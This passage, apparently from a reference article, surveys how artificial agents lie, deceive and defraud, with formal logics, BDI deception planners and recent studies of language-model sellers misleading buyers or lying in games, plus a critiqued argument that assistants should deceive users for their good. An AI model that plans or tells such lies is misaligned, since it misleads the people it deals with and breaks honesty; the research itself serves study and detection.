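# Deception and fraud in artificial agent societies: belief-desire-intention, cognitive, game-theoretic and organisational models

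## What is deception among artificial agents, and how did its study begin?

Research on deception among artificial agents draws on computer science, philosophy, psychology and economics. In this field, an agent is a program, robot or person that perceives its surroundings, decides and acts in pursuit of goals. Many agents that interact under shared rules form an agent society. The usual example is an online market where one program sells for its owner, another buys for a different owner, and each has information the other lacks. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried to work out when and how such agents mislead one another and what prevents it.

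The sale of a used car illustrates most of the main elements of deception among artificial agents. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) had a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) play the seller, gave it a private list of the car's defects and had a buyer ask about the car. They never told the seller to deceive, but it could do so by answering falsely, leaving out a defect, playing it down or giving evasive reassurance. Suppose that the defect is a gearbox that slips once the engine is hot, and that the buyer is also a program. If the seller's agent tries to mislead the buyer's agent, the seller's agent is the deceiver and the buyer's agent is its target.

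### Lies, bullshit, deception and fraud

Suppose a seller's agent tells a buyer's agent that a car's gearbox is sound. The seller's agent is lying if it believes that the gearbox slips and wants the buyer's agent to believe otherwise. If it has no information about the gearbox and gives that answer because it sells cars, the answer is bullshit, a statement made without caring whether it is true. An agent deceives when it intentionally causes another agent to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Deception is broader than lying because an agent can also deceive with a true statement, silence or an action, such as showing the car only while the engine is cold. Fraud is deception that gains something by breaking a rule or abusing a trusted role. A seller that forges an inspection certificate commits fraud, as does an inspector that is paid by the buyer but takes a bribe from the seller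 and then passes the car.

True statements can deceive. A seller who says "A mechanic passed this car in March" may be telling the truth, but the statement is misleading if the gearbox failed in April. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over groceries and had another model rate their honesty about their own price limits from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies and 1 means claims that mislead but are technically true. When only one side knew both limits, the informed agents' average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26 across the five models. An average near 1 could also come from a mix of outright lies and mere silence, but one of the paper's examples closely fits the definition of a misleading but technically true claim. In it, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered its goods at $1.95 as a "fair price".

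A lie can also fail to deceive. The buyer's agent may already hold a mechanic's report and disbelieve the seller. Or the owner may have replaced the gearbox without telling the selling agent, which then says "the gearbox is sound", believing this to be false, and so gives the buyer a true belief. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan define deception by its result, a false belief gained or kept or a true one lost or prevented, so by their definition neither lie deceives the buyer. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, defines deception only by what the deceiver believes and intends, and requires that the deceiver have some further goal. By this definition, the seller has engaged in deception. This definition is easier to apply to programs that store their beliefs explicitly, because a researcher can look them up.

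Keeping a secret is different from deceiving someone. In a test item from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent is selling a Honda Civic with an asking price of $15,000 and must not reveal that the owner would take $12,000. When the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, the agent can keep the secret without planting a false belief by replying "Make me an offer", but "I can't go below $15,000" would be a lie.

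### Minds, payoffs and populations

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture is a way of building an agent so that the reasons for its actions are recorded. The program stores beliefs about the world (the gearbox slips, the buyer has not driven the car), desires, which may conflict (sell today, sell for more than $14,000), and intentions, which are the desires it has committed to, together with plans for achieving them. In each cycle, it reads new input, revises its beliefs, checks which desires it could now achieve, commits to some of them and carries out the next step of a plan. It drops a plan once that plan has succeeded or can no longer succeed. Because it commits to intentions, it does not have to reconsider everything at every step. The architecture is useful for studying deception because researchers can inspect the agent's intent. They can check whether the program held the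 belief "the gearbox slips" when it sent the message "the gearbox is sound", and whether the buyer's false belief was a step in its plan.

To form such a plan, the seller's agent needs some model of what the buyer believes, wants and intends. Psychologists call the ability to model other minds "theory of mind". Sarkadi describes two accounts of how it works, both from research on children. In the first, the child applies general ideas about beliefs and desires to other people. In the second, the child imagines being in the other person's situation and uses its own mind to simulate theirs. A program can combine the two by storing the buyer's presumed beliefs and reasoning from them as the buyer would. An agent with first-order theory of mind can represent "the buyer thinks the gearbox is sound". Second-order theory of mind adds beliefs about beliefs, such as "the buyer thinks that I think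 it has noticed nothing".

Game theory studies agents' choices rather than their reasoning, and assigns each agent a payoff for every combination of choices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the example of a bag of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00. At a price *p* the buyer gains 2 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 1. In their protocol both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask they trade at the midpoint. Suppose they play a single round, each knows the other's limit, and both name $1.50. Each gains $0.50. A buyer that alone drops its bid to $1.40 gets no deal and gains nothing, and one that alone raises it to $1.60 pays $1.55 and gains only $0.45. The same holds for the seller with the directions reversed. The pair of offers is therefore an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which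 no agent gains by departing alone. Naming any other common price between $1.00 and $2.00 is also an equilibrium; the Nash bargaining solution, a rule for dividing gains, picks $1.50 because it maximises the product (2 − *p*)(*p* − 1). It is not an equilibrium for both to name their true limits, because against a bid of $2.00 a seller that asks $1.90 instead of $1.00 sells at $1.95 instead of $1.50.

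An agent-based simulation is a computer model that lets many simple agents interact and records the overall result. A researcher might create a thousand sellers that hide defects whenever earlier buyers failed to complain, pair them with buyers at random, let unsuccessful agents copy successful ones, and count the honest sellers after a few hundred rounds. The outcome may be one that no agent aimed at. *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) summarises a large simulation in which malicious deception emerged and undermined cooperation, and cooperation recovered when the agents had a decentralised way of regulating themselves. Such results depend heavily on the rules the modeller chooses.

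### The Minneapolis workshop and what came after

Researchers first brought these tools together under one heading on 9 May 1998, at a workshop in Minneapolis called "Deception, Fraud and Trust in Agent Societies". The organisers were Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone of Italy's National Research Council, Babak Sadighi Firozabadi of Imperial College London and Yao-Hua Tan of Erasmus University Rotterdam. Hettinga (1998), in *CFP*, forwarded their final call for papers to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts. In the call, the organisers observed that most agent models assumed secure and reliable communication. Agents would soon deal with strangers through electronic commerce, and encryption would be of limited help because it protects a message without showing whether the sender can pay its bills. The organisers also had a theoretical motive. The philosopher Paul Grice had explained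 conversation by principles of cooperation, which a liar exploits, and Umberto Eco had defined semiotics as the study of whatever can be used for lying. They invited papers using BDI models, cognitive models, game theory and theories from management science.

The workshop's participants were mostly interested in trust. *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Firozabadi, 1999), a report on the workshop, describes a varied and crowded meeting on trust and concludes that people treated deception as "a sort of game topic". Only one of the talks it reviews was mainly about deception. That talk presented GOLEM, a system in which agents trick one another into helping. Still, the two themes are hard to separate. Firozabadi and Andrew Jones argued at the workshop that a lie succeeds only if the target trusts the liar on the matter in question, so a theory of trust already explains the target's part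 in a deception, but not why the deceiver chose to mislead or how it picked the message.

The book that came out of the workshop, *Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies*, edited by Castelfranchi and Tan (2001), has the same imbalance. Going by the table of contents at the bookseller Powell's, the GOLEM chapter is again the only one of the twelve mainly about deception. In a 2002 review, *Trust in Virtual Societies*, Coelho called trust "the operative word", but named the GOLEM chapter as one of two that were reason enough to buy the book. Castelfranchi and Tan (2002) acknowledged the gap in *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies*, writing that there were several theories of trust but "fewer on deception!"

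Later editions moved further towards trust. The series was renamed "Trust in Agent Societies" and reached a 22nd edition in 2021, according to dblp's index of its proceedings, *International Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies (TRUST)*. The call for papers for the Budapest meeting, in AAMAS's *Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies* (2009), still included models of deception and fraud, but none of the eleven papers has either word in its title. In January 2022, Sarkadi searched for AI papers from 2000 onwards and found 1,480 with "deception" in the title or abstract and 10,493 with "trust", about seven times as many. The count is rough, because it misses work on lying or fraud that doesn't use the word "deception" and includes work on whether people trust AI products, which is a different subject. A separate series on deceptive AI began only in 2020, and its call for papers, EasyChair's *DeceptECAI2020*,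 opens with the statement that "there is no dominant theory of deception".

### Must artificial agents deceive?

Castelfranchi had meanwhile made a much bolder claim than the workshops did, in the talk *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, which became the article *Artificial liars* (2000). He grants that criminals will build malicious agents but focuses on agents that deceive for good reasons. A database may have to give an unauthorised user a wrong answer or a cover story to protect confidential data. A bidding agent should not reveal how much its owner would pay, and ordinary bargaining "must be deceptive". A personal assistant may mislead its user for the user's own good, as a doctor plays down side effects to avoid discouraging a patient.

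The database example is the strongest of these, but it doesn't justify the word "necessarily". If a database refuses to answer only when there is something to hide, the refusal gives the secret away. A cover story solves that problem, but so does refusing every question of that kind, whether or not there is a secret. Refusing them all makes the database less useful to honest users, so a designer may well prefer a cover story without needing one.

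Castelfranchi conflates secrecy and deception in his bargaining example. A low bid is an offer, not a claim about the bidder's limit, and a competent seller knows that buyers bid low. Language-model agents can bargain with few false claims. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), each buyer had a private type, high or low. On average, high-type buyers posed as low in only 4.0% of turns and low-type buyers posed as high in 1.4%, while buyers truthfully disclosed their type in roughly half of all turns. The grocery bargainers of Miceli-Barone and colleagues misled far more, but it did not help them, since the uninformed side usually got the better price. Training a small model to maximise its profit did make it a tougher and less honest bargainer, which is evidence of pressure towards deception but does not show that agents must deceive.

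Paternalistic advice is a policy choice. A doctor can instead name the side effects and explain how rare they are. Castelfranchi writes only that assistants should "probably" deceive us. Sarkadi and colleagues cite evidence that well-meant lies strengthen trust in the liar's kindness but weaken trust in the liar's integrity.

A survey, *AI Deception* (2025), makes the same prediction more generally: systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when circumstances trigger it. The used-car problem allows a fairly direct test. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave six leading models a product to sell and five factual questions to answer about it. The truth about a defective product would ruin the sale, and product quality affected misleading answers more than instructions or rewards did. Yet all six models complied when told to be honest,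 and one, GPT-5.5, hardly changed its answers however bad the product was. Motive also mattered in the simulated conversations of *AI-LieDar* (2024), where removing the reason to lie raised truthfulness by about 40%, although some models still lied after instructions to be truthful.

The most favourable evidence for Castelfranchi comes from a survival game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), in which agents announced their next move before making it. The announcement did not match the move in 44% of cases when agents had no permission to lie, and in 65% when they did. Some of these mismatches may be changes of mind rather than lies. Even if all of them were lies, they would show that deception is common when an agent has private information and something to gain, but more than half of the announcements made without permission to lie would still be honest. Castelfranchi was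 right that some agents would deceive, including well-meaning ones, but his examples do not show that an agent with a reason to deceive must do so.

Explanations of whether an agent deceives differ according to what researchers study. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) modellers study the single mind with its stored beliefs and plans, cognitive theorists study the agent that thinks as people do, game theorists study the strategic choice, and organisation theorists study the firm or institution in which agents hold their roles.

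## How are lying, deceiving and defrauding told apart in formal logic?

Even a researcher who can read a program's stored beliefs needs a rule to decide whether a message was a lie, a deception or a fraud. Logicians write these rules as formulas about what each agent believes, does, intends and is obliged to do. Let *a* be the seller's agent, *b* the buyer's agent and *p* the statement "the gearbox is sound".

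### Belief, action and trust

The belief operator B is written B(a, p), which means that agent *a* believes *p*. Logicians interpret it with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent believes *p* if *p* is true in every world it considers possible. Suppose *p* means that the gearbox is sound. A seller's agent with no information about the gearbox considers some worlds possible in which it is sound and others in which it slips, so the agent believes neither *p* nor ¬*p* (not *p*). Most of these logics also assume that an agent's beliefs are consistent and that it is never wrong about what it believes.

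The action operator E describes only successful action. E(a, p) means that agent *a* brings it about that *p*, so *p* must be true. If a buyer's agent ignores a message from a seller's agent, the seller's agent has not brought it about that the buyer's agent believes anything. In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) criticise an earlier definition by O'Neill that lacks such an operator. Under that definition, *a* deceives *b* if *a* believes *p* is false, intends *b* to believe *p*, and *b* does believe it. A seller who wants a buyer to believe a claim the seller thinks is false would then deceive the buyer even if the buyer already believed it before they met and the seller did nothing.

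At the Minneapolis workshop, Firozabadi and Jones used both operators to define a deceitful action. As Falcone and Firozabadi report it, the definition has three conditions:

- *a* does not believe *p*;
- *a* brings it about that *b* believes that *a* has sent the message *m*;
- *a* believes that *b* takes the sending of *m* as sufficient evidence for *p*.

If ∧ means "and", and S(b, x, p) means that *b* takes *x* as sufficient evidence for *p*, the formula is:

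¬B(a, p) ∧ E(a, B(b, E(a, m))) ∧ B(a, S(b, E(a, m), p))

The car sale meets all three conditions. The seller's agent believes that the gearbox slips, so it does not believe *p*. It sends the message "the gearbox is sound", and the buyer's agent registers who sent it. Because the buyer's agent has accepted the seller's word in earlier deals, the seller's agent expects it to do so again.

The buyer's agent will come to believe *p* only if it really does take the message as sufficient evidence, which the formula leaves open. In their view, every successful lie depends on this trust. The same message might not convince another buyer, and this buyer might ignore it if it came from another seller. If the seller's agent is wrong about the buyer's trust, the three conditions still hold but the deception fails, so the formula defines attempted deception. The same two researchers also give a simpler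 formula that requires success, in which *a* does not believe *p* but makes *b* believe it by delivering a message. Sakama and colleagues object that this can't be a definition of lying, because a seller whose lie nobody believes has still lied.

The condition that *a* does not believe *p* holds if *a* believes the opposite, but also if *a* has no opinion, so the definition covers bullshit as well as lies. It even covers some honest behaviour, because the formula does not represent what the sender intends the buyer to believe. For example, a program might forward a mechanic's certificate without any opinion about the gearbox, expecting the buyer to rely on the certificate. The program meets all three conditions, although it has misrepresented nothing.

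Demolombe, another speaker at the workshop, split trust into parts, which helps to show what different deceptions exploit. Falcone and Firozabadi list four properties. An agent is sincere if it believes what it says, credible if what it believes is true, cooperative if it says what it believes, and vigilant if it believes *p* whenever *p* is true. A buyer that trusts the seller's sincerity and credibility can infer from the message "the gearbox is sound" that the seller believes it, and from that belief that it is true. The first inference is wrong if the seller lied, and the second is wrong if the seller is honest but the gearbox failed overnight.

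Deception by silence exploits vigilance and cooperativity instead. The buyer reasons that if the gearbox slipped, the seller would believe it did (vigilance), and that if the seller believed it, the seller would say so (cooperativity). Since the seller has said nothing, the buyer concludes that the gearbox does not slip. A seller that keeps quiet about a defect therefore depends on the buyer's trust as much as a liar does.

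### Four kinds of dishonesty

Sakama and colleagues add the missing intention operator, I, and an operator for communication, C. In their logic, a lie is:

C(a, b, p) ∧ B(a, ¬p) ∧ I(a, B(b, p))

In words, *a* tells *b* that *p*, believes that *p* is false and intends *b* to believe *p*. The same operators also define bullshit, withholding information and half-truths. The table applies all four definitions to the car.

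| Act | What the seller's agent does | What it believes | What it intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Says the gearbox is sound | The gearbox slips | The buyer believes the gearbox is sound |
| Bullshit | Says the gearbox is sound | Neither that it is sound nor that it slips | Nothing in particular |
| Withholding information | Does not say that the gearbox slips | The gearbox slips | The buyer does not believe that it slips |
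| Half-truth | Says that a mechanic passed the car in March, but not that the gearbox slips | The statement about March is true, the gearbox slips, and the buyer will infer that it is sound | The buyer believes the statement and draws the false conclusion |

The program that forwards a certificate is no longer dishonest by these definitions. It communicates that a mechanic certified the gearbox, which it believes.

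Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, says that a liar, unlike a bullshitter, knows the statement is untrue. The later definition requires only that the liar believe it is untrue. That is an improvement, because a seller's agent who calls a gearbox sound while believing it faulty is lying, even if the owner has secretly replaced it. Some bullshitters also intend to be believed. Sakama and colleagues contrast a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends shares without caring whether the client buys them, with a salesperson on commission who knows nothing about a product but praises it and wants the customer to believe the praise. They prove that an agent that says *p* and intends the hearer to believe it is always doing exactly one of three things: speaking sincerely, lying, or bullshitting with intent.

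Under these definitions, two claims can together be a lie even if neither is a lie on its own. Suppose the seller's records show that a garage replaced the gearbox or the clutch, but not both, and do not show which. The seller's agent tells the buyer that the garage replaced the gearbox and that it replaced the clutch, and wants the buyer to believe both. Each claim is bullshit, because the agent has no belief about it either way. Together they are a lie, because the agent believes that they are not both true. A program that checked messages for lies one sentence at a time would miss this lie.

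Some lies don't fit the formula, because the liar cannot hope that anyone will believe the statement. Sakama and colleagues take an example from the philosopher James Mahon. A crime boss has found out that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells this man that there are no informants in the organisation. The agent knows this is false, and the boss knows that he knows. The boss wants the agent to believe that the boss believes it. To cover such cases, Sakama and colleagues add a second kind of lie, in which *a* intends *b* to believe that *a* believes *p*.

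Whether an agent has lied depends only on its message, beliefs and intention, but whether it has deceived also depends on the target. Sakama and colleagues therefore define deception by lying as a lie that causes the hearer to believe what the liar said. They describe deception in prose as producing a false belief, but their formula does not require the belief to be false. The seller whose gearbox was secretly replaced is therefore a deceiver under the formula but not under the prose description.

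They also rank the four acts. An agent should prefer a half-truth to withholding information, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to a lie, and should be no more dishonest than its goal requires. If agents followed this ranking, a buyer that caught a seller in a half-truth could still trust it not to lie, whereas a seller caught lying would presumably be willing to do the other three. But the ranking measures how far agents depart from their own beliefs, not how much they harm the target, and the remark about the inspection in March can leave the buyer with the same broken car as a lie would.

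In the same logic, an agent that lies to itself believes ¬*p* and intends to believe *p*. Since its beliefs must be consistent, it can believe *p* only if it stops believing ¬*p*, so it must intend to stop. Sakama and colleagues call an agent "rationally balanced" about a belief if it does not intend to give the belief up, so a rationally balanced agent cannot lie to itself. It can bullshit to itself, since it then has no belief to give up. Self-deception remains possible for agents that lack this balance. The result also concerns only what an agent intends to believe now. An agent that leaves a false note to mislead its later self avoids the contradiction, but the logic cannot express the passage of time.

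### What a lie does to the target's beliefs

Sakama and colleagues do not model how the hearer's beliefs change, but *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) does. It represents a lie as an operation on a model of what every agent considers possible. The operation applies only if the speaker believes the statement to be false, and it changes what the hearer believes.

The car sale needs only two worlds, one in which the gearbox is sound and one, the actual world, in which it slips. The seller's agent can tell them apart, but the buyer's agent considers both possible. When the seller's agent announces that the gearbox is sound, the buyer's agent discards every world in which the seller's agent does not believe this, leaving only the one with the sound gearbox. The buyer's agent now believes that the gearbox is sound and that the seller's agent believes so too. The seller's agent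 still believes that the gearbox slips, because the announcement has not changed which worlds it considers possible.

The same operation models a lie, a sincere statement and bluffing, van Ditmarsch's term for bullshit. The three differ only in what the speaker believes beforehand. A trusting target cannot tell them apart because its own beliefs change in the same way in all three cases.

Now suppose that the buyer's agent has already read a mechanic's report and believes that the gearbox slips. Van Ditmarsch describes three kinds of hearer:

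- **A credulous hearer** accepts every announcement. The buyer's agent considered only one world possible, and it now discards that world. Since an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and none are left, it believes everything, including that the gearbox is sound and that it slips.
- **A sceptical hearer** rejects an announcement that contradicts its beliefs. The buyer's agent goes on believing that the gearbox slips, although it may change its mind about what the seller believes.
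- **A revising hearer** ranks worlds by how plausible they are and believes what is true in the most plausible ones. After the announcement, the buyer's agent ranks the world with the sound gearbox highest and gives up its earlier belief.

The credulous hearer shows where the simple model fails, and it would be a poor design for a buyer. Either of the other two hearers could be reasonable. A buyer with yesterday's report should probably reject the seller's claim, while one with a two-year-old report might revise its belief. The logic does not determine which response is right, so the modeller has to decide in advance.

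The three accounts describe the encounter with the sceptical buyer differently. For Sakama and colleagues, the seller lied but did not deceive the buyer. For van Ditmarsch, the seller lied but did not change what the buyer believes about the gearbox. By Firozabadi and Jones's definition, the seller acted deceitfully if the seller expected the buyer to trust the message, and the attempt failed because the buyer did not trust it. The same lie succeeds with the revising buyer on all three accounts.

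A lie can also reveal the target's private information. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne and Bill each hear a whole number, from 0 upwards, and both know that their numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number, so he learns that she does not have 0. Bill then lies that he knows hers. Anne knows that Bill has 1 or 3. If he had 1, he could now work out that she has 2, so she believes him, wrongly concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. Bill can work out her number from this announcement. He knew that she had 2 or 4, but if she had 4, she would have known that he could not know her number and would have caught him lying. He now knows that she has 2, so his earlier claim has become true.

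*True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2016) studies statements that are false but become true when announced. In one example, two friends are undecided about going to a party. Someone falsely tells each of them that the other is going, and both decide to go. A statement can also become true because the hearer believes it. Suppose a seller tells a buyer, "The gearbox is sound, or you believe that it is." This is false if the gearbox slips and the buyer has no opinion. A buyer who accepts the statement concludes that the gearbox is sound, which makes the second half true. Comparing the statement with the facts after the conversation would not reveal that it was false when the seller made it.

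### When deception becomes fraud

Sakama and colleagues note that withholding information is wrong when an agent has promised to provide it, has a professional duty to do so or is clearly expected to, and that their logic cannot express any of these conditions. Deontic logic, the logic of duties, adds an operator for "it is obligatory that". The same operator can define permission, since an agent may do whatever it has no obligation to avoid. For example, a seller may keep its lowest price secret, but an inspector hired to report defects must disclose any it finds.

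*Formal definitions of fraud* (Sadighi Firozabadi, Tan and Lee, 1998) combines obligation with belief and action. According to Sakama and colleagues, it defines fraud as an agent violating one of its obligations and deceiving another agent into believing that the obligation has been fulfilled. The deceiver may believe that the obligation is unfulfilled or have no belief about whether it is. A further operator, "attempts to bring it about that", covers cases in which nobody believes the fraudster.

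Trade documents were an obvious application. Bons, Dignum and colleagues (2000) explain in *A Formal Analysis of Auditing Principles for Electronic Trade Procedures* that trading partners who do not trust each other exchange documents to verify that each has done its part. One example is the bill of lading, a carrier's receipt for cargo that also gives its holder a right to the goods. Suppose a contract obliges an exporter to load a crate of gearboxes by 1 June, but the exporter loads it on 9 June.

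If the exporter presents a bill with the true date, it has broken its obligation but deceived nobody. If it presents a bill dated 1 June and the buyer believes the date, it has committed fraud. The same is true if the exporter presents the bill without knowing when the crate went aboard. If the contract's deadline were 30 June instead, the false date would still deceive the buyer about when loading took place, but it would not be fraud as far as the deadline is concerned, because the exporter would have met the deadline and the buyer would be right to think so.

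However, the contract or the law may also oblige the exporter to state the date truthfully. The deception is then fraud, because the false date violates that obligation and a buyer who trusts the document believes that the exporter has fulfilled it. More generally, if a market's rules oblige every agent to tell the truth, almost every successful lie in it is a fraud. How sharply the definition separates fraud from deception therefore depends on the market's rules. The definition also does not require any gain, so in that respect it is broader than the everyday idea of fraud as cheating for profit.

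In *Trust and deception in multi-agent trading systems*, Finnie, Sun and Barker (2005) see no need to distinguish fraud from deception. They argue that fraud depends on deception and that both aim at an advantage, and from then on they write only of deception. That may be enough for a buyer's agent that only wants to avoid being misled, but a marketplace that has to decide whom to punish needs the distinction, because the exporter with the later deadline and no duty to state the date has broken no rule.

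Electronic documents also permit a fraud in which every statement about the cargo is true. A carrier usually issues a paper bill of lading as a set of several originals and states their number on the bill, so a buyer who holds the full set can be fairly sure that nobody else has the same right to the goods. Lee, Nguyen and Pagnoni point out in *Securing Uniqueness of Rights e-Documents* that this assumption fails for electronic documents. An exporter could send identical files, each describing the cargo correctly, to two buyers and collect payment from both. The exporter would violate its obligation to transfer the right only once, but each buyer would believe that the exporter had met this obligation.

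### What the logics leave out

In the basic versions of these logics, an agent either believes a statement or does not, whereas trust usually comes in degrees. At the Minneapolis workshop, Castelfranchi and Falcone modelled the decision whether to rely on another agent using a degree of trust, which depends on how certain an agent is of its beliefs about the other's ability and willingness. Finnie and colleagues deliberately left such measures out because they wanted to understand the form of a deceiver's reasoning. They list eight rules of inference, including some "with trick". Ordinarily, a buyer reasons that if a seller offers goods then the goods are available, and so concludes from this seller's offer that the goods are available. In the trick version, the buyer starts from the same premises and concludes that the goods are not available. This describes a suspicious buyer's reasoning,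 but the rules do not specify when a buyer should become suspicious. A degree of trust could do that, for instance by having the buyer switch rules when its trust falls below some level.

Van Ditmarsch also leaves out intention. He defends the choice by comparison with the standard theory of belief revision, which describes how an agent absorbs new information but not why the agent accepted it. This defence works for his main question, what follows from a lie once it is told, but less well for deciding what counts as a lie. The narrator of the Grimm fairy tale that opens his paper, about roasted fowls that fly, satisfies the precondition for lying as fully as a dishonest seller does. Sakama and colleagues can exclude the narrator, who does not intend anyone to believe the story. Ågotnes and colleagues simplify further by leaving out the speaker, so any false announcement counts as a lie,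 even an honest mistake. They acknowledge that this is not the traditional idea of lying, but it does little harm in a study of how making an announcement changes whether it is true.

Van Ditmarsch's logic also leaves out effort, penalties and probability. He mentions that detecting lies takes a lot of effort, which gives hearers a reason to believe most of what they hear, and suggests that game theory could attach a penalty to being caught. He contrasts his approach with that of economists, who assign probabilities to lying and telling the truth. In his logic, a hearer always believes a lie unless the hearer already believes the opposite.

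Sakama and colleagues include part of the motive. In a "lie with objective", the seller wants the customer to reach a further conclusion, such as a decision to buy. The seller believes that the customer has not reached it yet but will if told that the product is of high quality, so the seller says that it is. This comes close to the further goal in Sarkadi's definition of deception. However, the formula leaves out the seller's profit and risk, so it can describe why a lie would be useful but not predict whether the seller will tell it. Sakama and colleagues reply, in effect, that people need an account of what dishonesty is before they can judge whether a dishonest act was justified.

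Agents in these logics believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. This limitation is harder to defend, and Sakama and colleagues themselves call it "not very realistic". If a buyer's agent believes a bill of lading that puts the loading on 1 June, it cannot also believe a warehouse receipt that shows the crate still on the quay on 8 June. Real buyers and programs may file both documents without comparing them. These logics cannot represent a fraud that relies on such an oversight.

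## How does a belief-desire-intention agent plan a deception?

An agent planning a deception starts from the belief it wants the target to hold and looks for a message or an action that will produce it, whereas the logical definitions classify a message after an agent has sent it. BDI agents already plan backwards from their goals. To plan a deception, they need goals about another agent's beliefs and some representation of that agent's mind.

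### Stealing help in a world of blocks

*Deceiving in GOLEM* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis, 1998) showed how one program can trick another into working for it. GOLEM uses the blocks world, a standard toy setting for AI planning in which programs stack blocks into structures. According to *The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013), the agents try to build different structures from the same blocks, and each can move blocks itself or ask another agent for help. An agent that asks for help delegates part of its plan, and an agent that agrees adopts the other's goal and pursues it as if it were its own. The agents differ in their abilities and in how readily they delegate and adopt, and these preferences serve as simple personalities.

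Suppose one agent wants to build a tower and another wants to build an arch, and both structures need the only long block. If the arch builder knew about the tower, it would refuse to hand over the block, so the tower builder has a reason to hide its goal. Falcone and Firozabadi report that deception in GOLEM comes only from conflicts, and this is a conflict between plans for the blocks. Agents can also have conflicting social goals. An agent that delegates whatever it can may meet one that helps only those who cannot do the work themselves. The first agent will then get help only if it pretends the block is too heavy for it.

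GOLEM's agents can deceive each other about their own abilities, goals and personalities. They can also deceive each other about the blocks, because each agent sees parts of the world that others do not. Suppose the arch builder wrongly thinks there is a second long block behind a wall. The tower builder deceives passively if it notices the mistake and says nothing, and actively if it causes the mistake, either with a lie ("there is another one behind the wall") or with a bluff, such as setting off towards the wall as if to fetch the block. Falcone and Firozabadi's list also includes accidental deception, which can happen because agents do not know all the effects of their actions. Definitions that require an intention to mislead exclude accidental deception.

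A GOLEM agent cannot lie about the requests it has made or plans to make. According to Dias and colleagues, such lies require second-order reasoning, which GOLEM does not have. For example, the tower builder can claim to be weak, but it cannot plan the lie "I have already asked everyone else".

### Attacking a neighbouring belief

Many BDI models do not allow degrees of belief. Parsons and Giorgini, in *On using degrees of belief in BDI agents*, call this simplification understandable but say it discards information people use when they reason. This simplification also restricts a deceiver, which often needs only to create some doubt.

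*Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* (De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues, 2003) represents beliefs as probabilities. Its simulator, Mouth of Truth, uses a belief network, a diagram whose points stand for claims and whose links show how the probability of one claim depends on another. A sender that wants a receiver to doubt a fact chooses what to say by its effect on the receiver's network. The sender does not have to deny the fact itself. In an example from Dias and colleagues, a sender tries to cast doubt on "it rained" by claiming that the floor outside is dry.

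The car sale shows why this can work better than a denial. Suppose the buyer gives a 50% probability that the gearbox slips. It also thinks that a car with a slipping gearbox has a 20% chance of finishing a long motorway trip without trouble, and that a car with a sound gearbox has an 80% chance. The seller can choose between two false messages:

- **"The gearbox is sound."** Every seller says this, so the buyer hardly reacts and lowers the probability of a slipping gearbox from 50% to 45%.
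- **"I drove it to the coast last week without any trouble."** If the buyer is certain that this is true, the probability falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%. If the story only raises the buyer's probability of a trouble-free trip to 70%, the result is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%.

The story about the coast is the better lie even if the buyer only half believes it, so how far a receiver believes a message matters as much as what follows from it. De Rosis and colleagues discuss several criteria a receiver may apply, including how plausible the content is, how well informed the source is and how safe the information is. They applied the model to a simplified version of Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which one player tries to make a questioner misidentify the players. An evaluation study led them to revise part of their method.

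The simulator's weakness, as Dias and colleagues point out, is that the sender reasons as if the receiver shared its beliefs and rules of inference. If the buyer knows that this type of gearbox slips only in town traffic, a trouble-free motorway trip is no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 50%. A seller that does not know this would still expect the story to work.

### Lies, bullshit and deception in Jason

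A deceiver can avoid this mistake by storing the target's beliefs separately from its own. In *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018) programmed a dishonest agent in Jason, a language for BDI agents.

The programming language Jason stores an agent's beliefs in a list called the belief base and labels each one with its source. If a seller says that a car is safe, the buyer's program stores the belief "car 1 is safe" with the label "source: seller". Jason also distinguishes between believing that a statement is false and having no belief about it. In Caminada's terms, a seller who makes a statement it believes is false is lying, and one who makes a statement it has no belief about is bullshitting. A program can distinguish the two by looking the statement up in the seller's belief base.

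To plan a deception, the seller must predict what the buyer will conclude from the message. The seller's belief base is not enough for this, so its program must also contain entries about the buyer, such as "the buyer believes that a car with a sound gearbox is worth buying". The message may be a lie, bullshit or a misleading truth.

The 2018 agent works only under complete certainty. It does not predict whether the buyer will believe it, and it does not compare messages by simulating their effects.

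### Simulating the buyer

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, added both. In their model, a deceiver answers a target's question. Let *p* be "the gearbox is sound" and *q* be "this car is worth buying". The seller believes *p* and *q* are false and wants the buyer to believe *q*. It also believes the buyer accepts the rule "if *p*, then *q*". The buyer does not know whether *p* is true, so it asks the seller.

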